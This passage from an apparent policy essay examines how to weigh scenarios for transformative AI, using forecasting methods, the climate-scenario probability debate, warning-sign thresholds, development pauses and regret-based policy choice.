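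Simulation starts with mechanisms but produces dates, which have the problems described earlier. It could also produce probabilities for scenarios if the modellers sorted the runs by path. For example, if compute growth stalled and automated research then accelerated progress in 1,200 of 10,000 runs, the model's probability for New Engine would be 12%. The reader could then see which inputs those runs had in common. But a model can't produce runs with a mechanism it doesn't contain. LLM Hybrid would get no runs unless someone added a chance of discovering a new method, and that number would again be a guess.

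### Forecasting nearer events

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed another combination in their *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write scenarios, then look for events in the next few years that would be more likely in some scenarios than in others. Forecasters estimate the chances of those events, and the planners use both the forecasts and the outcomes to judge which future seems to be approaching. The events are near enough for the forecasters to build up a track record.

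A good question has an answer that is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a planner considers three scenarios: compute scaling drives progress (40%), automated research drives it (30%), or AI stays on a plateau (30%). She could ask whether some new model will set a record on a well-known test by the end of 2028. If the chance of a "yes" is 99% in the first two scenarios and 90% on a plateau, a "yes" lowers the probability of a plateau only from 30% to 28%.

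She could instead ask whether the best model at the end of 2028 will have used less training compute than the best model of 2027. She thinks the chance is 5% if scaling drives progress, 50% if automated research does, and 30% if progress plateaus.

| Scenario | Before | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute scaling | 40% | 8% | 51% |
| Automated research | 30% | 58% | 20% |
| Plateau | 30% | 35% | 28% |

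The calculation needs her starting probabilities, so it doesn't remove the original problem. But whatever numbers she started with, a "yes" multiplies the odds of automated research relative to scaling by ten, because 50% is ten times 5%. Two planners who disagree about the scenarios could both accept that factor and update in the same direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed this approach into conditional trees. Experts suggest nearer events that would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, then later events that would matter if the earlier ones happened. Questions about these events form branches, each with its own conditional probabilities. This method helps avoid questions that are easy to answer but have little to do with the outcome.

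Even good questions may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists, some concerned about the danger from AI and others sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of the dispute concerned what would happen long after 2030.

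Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) started from scenarios, as Scoblic and Tetlock recommend. They discussed four scenarios set in 2030, then put forecasting questions to a workshop of about 20 people. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warn that the results could easily change. A scenario set with dozens of questions needs many more forecasters than a single survey question does.

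Some near-term forecasts of AI have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's survey of late 2025, reports that AI had beaten most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which almost matched the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

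These results support asking short-range questions, because experts can compare those forecasts with events within weeks or months, while nobody can check their median date of 2050 for AGI that soon. But the results don't show whether that date should be earlier, or by how much. Experts can underestimate progress on programming tasks and still be right that the rest of cognitive work will take decades.

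Conditional forecasts can also estimate a scenario's effects. Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen to the American economy if AI progress was rapid. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. Economists gave an 80% chance to a range of 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. So an exact probability for each scenario would resolve only a small part of an economic planner's uncertainty.

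### Reasons to leave the numbers out

A number can look more reliable than the judgement behind it. If a planner writes that New Engine has a 12% chance, readers will assume that she can tell 12% from 8% or 20%. She probably can't, and others may repeat the figure without her explanation. LEAP's own report presented its 23% as a probability, even though the people who had designed the question were checking the text.

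Seeing a number also affects people's later judgements. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65, even though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question. A published probability for AGI has some connection to the subject, so people have more reason to stay close to it.

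The format of a question can matter even more. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds and saw examples, such as the chance that lightning strikes a person. Murphy replied that this is mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities, which seems right. Answers to a question about three broad scenarios shouldn't vary nearly as much. But some routes to AGI may have small probabilities, and it would be hard to distinguish 1% from 0.01% with a survey.

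The most general argument for leaving probabilities out is deep uncertainty. Analysts use this term when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of a system or the probabilities of its inputs. The Centre for Future Generations describes AI as deeply uncertain, and says that rapid feedback loops and political uncertainty limit the value of historical analogies and complicate long-range scenario planning as well as forecasting. Someone who can't choose between models of automated research can't get a meaningful probability by averaging them, since the weights would be as uncertain as the models.

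In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010) and later work, the philosopher Gregor Betz argues instead for forecasts that state only what is possible, and distinguishes several grades of possibility. Scientists have verified a possibility if they have shown that it is consistent with everything they know, and refuted it if they have shown that it isn't. Between these are possibilities that have been described but neither verified nor refuted. There may also be possibilities that nobody has thought of yet.

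This is stricter than calling a scenario "plausible", which may only mean that nobody has checked it. In the New Engine scenario, for example, if the bottleneck is a shortage of chips, nobody has shown that automated research could accelerate progress without more of them, but nobody has refuted it either. A report in Betz's style would state this explicitly, so researchers would know where to look.

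Verifying a possibility is hard, though. A simulation run that reaches AGI by 2035 shows only that the model's assumptions allow it. Betz has raised the same problem for climate models, which contain simplifications known to be false, and has looked for ways around it. Grades of possibility also don't help a planner choose between two verified scenarios when she can prepare for only one. Planners have methods for choosing policies without probabilities, but using them doesn't make two scenarios equally likely.

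### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The scenarios differed in their assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, and the IPCC explicitly declined to assign them probabilities. Climate scientists used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

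The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that a government deciding how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C of warming has to know whether it is likely, and that if the specialists don't say, less informed people will guess. To show how arbitrary such guesses could be, he combined emissions scenarios with different estimates of how strongly the climate responds, and counted each combination equally. The share of results above 3.5°C was 23% with one selection and 39% with a smaller one.

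Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, but the century's emissions can be observed only once and depend on choices people haven't made yet. They feared that expert guesses would make policymakers ignore the real uncertainty.

Others soon did what Schneider had predicted. Later in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper explicitly assumed that the scenarios were equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C. The problem became more serious with a later set of four emissions pathways, which also had no probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, but many studies presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

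Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use of RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020. The pathway required the world to burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which had become less and less plausible as clean energy got cheaper. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 closely, so it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Both claims can be true, because the pathways differ little in the early decades and a great deal later.

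In its 2021 report, the IPCC said the likelihood of such high emissions was low, but gave no figure. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues have since designed new scenarios for the climate models that will inform its next assessment. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than the old one, whose emissions they now call implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. By 2026 the specialists had dropped the extreme case because they judged it implausible, but they still hadn't given each remaining scenario a probability.

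Schneider was right about how people would use the scenarios, but it is less clear that probabilities would have prevented the mistake. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues found that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in even the IPCC's most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario. A panel of experts asked at the time might have given high emissions a large probability. That estimate would have helped only if someone had kept revising it, because people could have gone on using it after the trend behind it ended.

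High-emissions scenarios were also attractive for practical purposes, regardless of their probability, because strong warming makes the effects in a model easier to distinguish from natural variation. Early AGI similarly appeals to writers and planners because its effects would be large and come soon.

### Ranges and rankings

Looser statements of likelihood, such as the IPCC's judgement that very high emissions were unlikely, are a middle option between listing scenarios without probabilities and giving each one a number. They suit someone who has some evidence about the scenarios but not enough to choose a number.

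Ranking scenarios from most to least likely is the least demanding method for a forecaster. If three scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, the top one must have a probability of at least a third, the middle one at most a half, and the last at most a third. With eight scenarios, the top one could have a probability of only 12.5%. Readers could easily mistake the top scenario in a long list for a prediction, so the forecaster should also state whether it is more likely than all the others combined.

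Ranges carry more information. If a forecaster gives the three scenarios 50–80%, 10–30% and 5–10%, a reader can check whether the ranges are consistent. The probabilities must total 100%, and the last two can't exceed 40% together, so the first must be at least 60%. The forecaster should therefore narrow the first range to 60–80%, which she can do without choosing a single figure for any scenario.

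Verbal labels with fixed ranges are easier to collect from a group, but they need careful design. In *Instructions*, an online survey form about AI scenarios, respondents rate the "likelihood (plausibility)" of each condition, as if the two were the same thing. The scale runs from "very unlikely" (5–20%) to "very likely" (80–95%), so someone who thinks a condition has a 1% chance cannot answer accurately.

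Readers may not interpret such labels as the writer intended. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's vocabulary, in which "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 10%. Many people gave it a much higher number, even with the official definitions available. Their estimates were closer when each sentence included the numerical range beside the words. Planners should therefore include the range with the label, as in "unlikely (5–20%)".

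For Qureshi's scenarios, ranges seem better than either seven exact probabilities or none. Her trial model was too sensitive to produce numbers she trusted, but that sensitivity could have set the width of the ranges. If the model's estimates for New Engine had ranged from 2% to 25%, readers would at least have learned that she considered it neither negligible nor the expected future. They would also need a range for TAI arriving after 2035 or never.

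## Using and revising a scenario set

A planner with a set of scenarios doesn't know which one she is in, and she usually has to choose policies before she finds out. She can decide in advance what evidence would distinguish the scenarios, and look for policies that would do tolerably well in all of them.

### Deriving warning signs

A warning sign is an observation, stated in advance, that would favour one scenario over the others. To find one, a planner asks what she would see in a given scenario but not in the others. She then sets a threshold, so that two people looking at the same figures would agree on whether the sign has appeared. She also sets a review date, after which its absence counts against the scenario. "AI plays a growing part in research" is a poor warning sign because it is true in most scenarios and has no threshold or review date.

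A single measurement rarely shows which of Qureshi's seven scenarios is unfolding. The five from her tree differ in whether extra compute still brings gains, how much of AI research is automated, and how fast capabilities rise, so a planner has to consider all three together. The planner could call a bottleneck serious if, for a whole year, the compute in the largest training runs fails to double, or a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer than 8 points on the Epoch index, about half the usual gain. Other thresholds would be just as defensible, but the planner has to set them before the results come in.

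| Scenario | Observation expected there and not in the others | Threshold | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Compute keeps paying off while people still do most AI research | No serious bottleneck, and AI does under half of AI research | End of 2029 |
| Dual Engine | Compute keeps paying off and automated research speeds up progress | No serious bottleneck, AI does over half, and progress runs at 1.5 times the 2025 rate for a year | End of 2028 |
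| Rising Tide | Scaling stalls, then resumes after AI revenue or investment rises | A serious bottleneck for a year, then a year without one | End of 2030 |
| New Spark | Scaling stalls but progress holds steady | A serious bottleneck for a year, AI does over half, and progress stays near the 2025 rate | End of 2029 |
| New Engine | Scaling stalls and progress speeds up anyway | As for New Spark, but at 1.5 times the 2025 rate | End of 2029 |
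| LLM Hybrid | A new design beats language models that had far more compute | It matches the best language model with a tenth of the training compute | End of 2028 |
| Intelligent Network | Narrow systems together do whole jobs that none could do alone | The group completes half of a set of jobs on which every member fails | End of 2028 |

Straight Path is the hardest scenario to confirm because it depends partly on automated research not taking off, and even in 2029 that might still happen the following year. The slow branches also need a sign that would confirm them, such as two years of progress at less than half the 2025 rate.

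The planner should draw a conclusion by each date, but she should also look at the evidence before then. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting.

Signs based on a public test go out of date quickly. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. After that, the leading models' scores were so similar that the test could hardly distinguish between them. A table in Sarma and colleagues' review shows AI well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, although an earlier chapter reports a score of about 85% in February 2026.

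Developers can also tune a system for a test. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard, for example, differed substantially from the one it released. Planners should therefore prefer tests that outsiders keep secret and renew. They have less choice of evidence on automated research, because the companies hold the figures and each has reasons not to publish them if its rivals don't.

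### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make governments reconsider their plans. One is AI systems completing multi-week software projects without human help. The other is them substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Sarma and colleagues use both only as reasons to revise scenarios with longer timelines, but a planner can also ask what each event would show about Qureshi's tree.

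The software trigger separates the fast scenarios from the plateau and slow progress. It does little to separate the fast scenarios from each other, since a system could gain this ability through more compute, automated research or a new method. The trigger also needs to specify a success rate, because a system that finishes half of its projects is much less useful than one that finishes nine in ten, and will probably appear earlier.

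The research trigger is evidence for Dual Engine, New Spark and New Engine, and against Straight Path. It is less informative about Rising Tide, where automated research may or may not begin. To tell New Spark from New Engine, the planner also needs to know the rate of progress, and to tell either from Dual Engine, she needs to know whether scaling has stalled.

Passing 50% doesn't show that the research loop is strong, either. As in the earlier example of two training processes, the part that doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI did half of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. It also matters what the percentage measures, because AI systems could write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment.

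Neither example comes with a date, and Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such thresholds as automatic triggers for a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. These are good reasons not to make the response automatic, but a government that commits to nothing can ignore every sign, as governments have ignored earlier ones. It could instead commit to a review within, say, 30 days of AI crossing a threshold, and leave the response open.

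### The 2025 tree in October 2026

Qureshi published her seven scenarios for Convergence Analysis in February 2025. Twenty months later, the evidence described earlier changes their standing as follows.

| Branch | Change in support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues and automated research adds a little (not named by Qureshi) | Gained most | Chip stocks are still growing fast, and AI helps with research, but probably not enough for the loop to sustain itself |
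| Dual Engine | Gained | It needs the same conditions and a stronger loop |
| Straight Path | Mixed | Scaling has held up, but AI's growing part in research makes it less likely that the loop never begins |
| Rising Tide, New Spark, New Engine | Lost slightly | The serious bottleneck they start with has not appeared |
| LLM Hybrid | Lost slightly | Language models improved at tasks that sceptics thought they might never manage |
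| Intelligent Network | Little change | Developers do run AI systems in groups, but mostly as copies of general models, not as narrow specialists |
| Plateau, slow progress | Lost for the near term | Progress has matched or beaten most near-term forecasts |

Most of these changes are small, because the tree runs to 2035. Suppose a planner had given a serious bottleneck a 60% chance over the ten years, with every month equally likely. Twenty months without one would lower her estimate only to about 56%. Someone who had expected the bottleneck in 2025 or 2026 should lower her estimate much more.

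LLM Hybrid lost support because one argument for it weakened. Sceptics had cited language models' poor results on the original ARC puzzles as evidence that they lacked generality. Qureshi had already noted in her report that OpenAI's o-series models partly undermined this argument, and the later scores on ARC-AGI-2 weaken it further. These scores don't show that language models can learn on the job, so the other main argument for the scenario is unaffected.

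Present evidence can't separate several of the branches:

- **Dual Engine and its weaker neighbour** differ only in how much automated research adds, and the estimates of that depend on disputed figures for past progress.
- **New Spark and New Engine** both begin after a bottleneck that hasn't occurred, so nothing observed so far bears on the difference between them.
- **Straight Path and Rising Tide** may look alike if revenue arrives early. AI companies' income has grown quickly enough to help pay for compute, which could mean that an indirect loop prevented a bottleneck. Qureshi's tree has a place only for loops that overcome one.
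- **Straight Path and LLM Hybrid** overlap in reasoning models such as o1, which analysts could count under either, as noted earlier.

The first pair matters most to a government in 2026, and companies could help tell its two scenarios apart by publishing how much AI speeds up their research. For the last two pairs, more data won't help until someone redraws the boundaries between the scenarios.

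Someone other than the author should carry out such a check. In the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (2025), the team that wrote an older set of scenarios reviews it and concludes that it correctly expected AI and quantum computing to advance in sudden steps, citing the arrival of generative AI from 2022. The example is fair, but "sudden steps" has no threshold, and a sympathetic reviewer could find a step in almost any technology's history. If the team had specified a size and a date beforehand, readers could have checked the claim themselves.

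### Adding deliberate restraint

Qureshi's tree leaves out the question of deliberate restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. That month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that this was necessary.

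A reviewer who recorded the pauses as bottlenecks would misjudge how they end. Spending can end a chip shortage by increasing production, but it can't buy an exemption from a treaty. A pause ends when the people who imposed it change their minds, which could happen overnight.

In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios, AI may plateau because of natural bottlenecks or policy decisions to restrain it. They describe the same level of AI in both cases, which is enough for asking what security risks it would bring, but not for estimating how long the plateau will last.

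The repair is to begin the tree with the question proposed earlier, about whether anyone is holding AI back and what the limits cover.

| Restraint | Effect on the branches |
|---|---|
| None | The tree stays as it was |
| One company pauses for weeks or months | No branch closes, but the lead may pass to a rival |
| Major developers or governments limit training compute | Straight Path, Dual Engine and Rising Tide close while the limit holds. New Spark and New Engine stay open if research can continue on existing chips |
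| They limit automated research as well | All five tree scenarios close while the limits hold. LLM Hybrid and Intelligent Network stay open, but progress is slower |

The 2026 pauses belong in the second row. They closed no branch, and two weeks is about 0.04 years of progress. But they show that developers will sometimes stop, which makes the lower rows harder to dismiss.

A longer halt would change the results considerably. In the earlier calculation, which measured progress by 2035 in years at the 2025 rate, Straight Path reached 10, New Engine 18 and Dual Engine 20. If every developer stopped at the start of 2028 and resumed three years later, and all later developments were delayed by three years, those figures would fall to 7, 9 and 11. If TAI was 10 years of progress away in 2025, it would arrive by 2035 in all three scenarios without the halt, but only in Dual Engine with it.

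Dual Engine loses more progress by 2035 from the halt because the three lost years come from the period when automated research runs at triple speed. The halt delays arrival by three years in every scenario. The delay might be shorter if companies kept buying chips during the halt and could use them all as soon as it ended.

Restraint also has preconditions. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, describe writing a scenario in which America and China agree to pause before either has an AI system that outperforms the best programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which did not exist, so they added earlier in the story a crash programme to develop it. The two lower rows of the table therefore need a warning sign well before any agreement, such as a successful trial of verification equipment in a working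 data centre by the end of 2027.

Countries might also slow each other's AI projects without an agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexander Wang that states deter a rival's bid for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage it. Sabotage would slow particular projects at unpredictable times, so a planner who thought it likely to last would need to give it its own value.

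After adding the question, she has to revise the older signs. If training compute stops doubling, she must first find out why. Otherwise she could mistake a treaty for a shortage, conclude that scaling has failed, and be surprised when scaling resumes. She should also keep the 2025 version of the tree, so that others can see that it left out restraint, which was added later rather than predicted.

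Not every surprise deserves a new question. A surprise that would neither close a branch nor change a decision can go in a footnote.

### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A scenario set also lets a planner test a policy by asking what it would do in each scenario. Turner and Kokotajlo recommend writing this out step by step, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest. Their example is making AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a company is using an AI system to speed up its research 50-fold, isn't sure the system is safe, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability might have prevented some earlier releases, but it wouldn't settle whether the company should shut the system down. They accept that liability could help with other problems, and that a policy which works in one plausible story may be bad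 overall.

Suppose an agency can afford only one of these policies:

- **Compute reporting**, which requires companies to declare large chip clusters and training runs.
- **Monitoring research automation**, which requires them to declare how much of their research AI does.
- **General readiness**, which pays for expert staff, testing facilities and emergency plans.

The agency's staff trace each policy through three scenarios and score it out of 10. The scores are invented.

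| Policy | Scaling | Strong research loop | New method | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Monitoring research automation | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| General readiness | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Compute reporting has no regret under scaling, where it is the best choice. Its regret is 5 if there is a strong research loop (8 − 3) and 4 if someone finds a new method (5 − 1), so its largest regret is 5. General readiness has a regret that is never above 2. An agency that wants to minimize its largest regret should choose general readiness, and it can do so without estimating any probabilities.

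Now suppose the staff believe that scaling has an 80% chance and the other two scenarios 10% each. Compute reporting then has the highest expected score, at 6.8 (0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1), compared with 5.9 for general readiness and 3.4 for monitoring.

The two methods give different answers only if the staff are fairly confident in one scenario. With these scores, general readiness also has the highest expected score whenever neither scaling nor a strong research loop has more than a 60% chance. Monitoring has the highest expected score if the research loop's chance is above 60%, and compute reporting does if scaling's chance is above two-thirds. If scaling's chance is between 60% and two-thirds, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other scenarios.

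So the agency doesn't need probabilities if nobody well informed would put any scenario above 60%. If some advisers say 40% and others 55%, they can stop arguing, because the choice is the same. If some say 50% and others 80%, the choice depends on who is right, and the agency should pay for a better estimate or look for a sign that would settle the disagreement.

The scores also matter, and they are guesses too. General readiness would still have the smallest maximum regret if its score under scaling fell from 6 to 4, but at 3 it would only tie.

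### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than three policies and three scenarios. For larger problems, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose a method called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for a strategy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

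In a study for RAND, analysts first sort what they know under four headings: the actions available, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. They turn the relationships into a computer model, which generates hundreds to millions of scenarios. They then propose a strategy, have the computer search for futures in which the strategy fails, revise it, and search again.

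Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the coming century. They rejected several candidates before settling on a strategy that sets environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to reach them, as long as the cost stays within limits. It did well in a wide range of futures under four ideas of what makes a future desirable. They then asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for the people such a policy would affect, to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the strategies again with those surprises added to the model.

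The strategy that survived was adaptive, and an AI agency could likewise build warning signs into its policy. For example, it could begin with general readiness and draft rules for compute reporting, then bring them into force if training compute was still doubling every year at the end of 2027.

Lempert and colleagues would object to Qureshi's seven scenarios because they hold that any small set of stories about the future is bound to be wrong, and that a policy built around them may fail when something else happens. Her tree omits restraint, for example. But their method, robust decision making, requires a model that turns assumptions into outcomes, and researchers disagree about what a model of AI progress should contain. Qureshi's abandoned model might have been more useful for this method than for forecasting, because the method uses a model's sensitivity to its assumptions to find the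 conditions in which a policy fails.

A critic can object that choosing the scenarios already gives them weights. Anything left out gets a weight of zero, and anything included can determine the result, however unlikely it is. Suppose the agency adds a scenario in which governments agree to limit training compute. They can't enforce the limit without knowing where the chips are, so compute reporting scores 9 and the other two policies score 3 each. The largest regret rises from 2 to 6 for general readiness and from 5 to 6 for monitoring. It stays at 5 for compute reporting, so the agency would now choose that policy instead of general readiness, even though nobody has said how likely the agreement is.

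Using more scenarios doesn't remove the problem. If analysts count the futures in which a policy does well, the count depends on how they divided up the possibilities, as it did with the routes to TAI. In the original table, compute reporting and monitoring each do well, meaning they score at least 7, in one scenario out of three. If analysts split scaling into two versions with the same scores, compute reporting does well in two out of four and monitoring in one out of four. When a computer draws a million futures, analysts make the same kind of choice by setting the ranges it draws from.

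Lempert and colleagues have a partial reply. They want the set to be varied enough that some member comes close to whatever happens, and they end by describing the bet decision-makers would be making if they didn't prepare for the few futures in which their strategy fails. In the example, an agency that still prefers general readiness is betting against an agreement to limit compute. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, it should accept the bet only if it gives the agreement less than about a 22% chance. Judging that is easier than assigning a probability to every scenario, but the threshold depends on how likely the other three are relative to one another. It would be 40% if a new method were the only alternative to the agreement.
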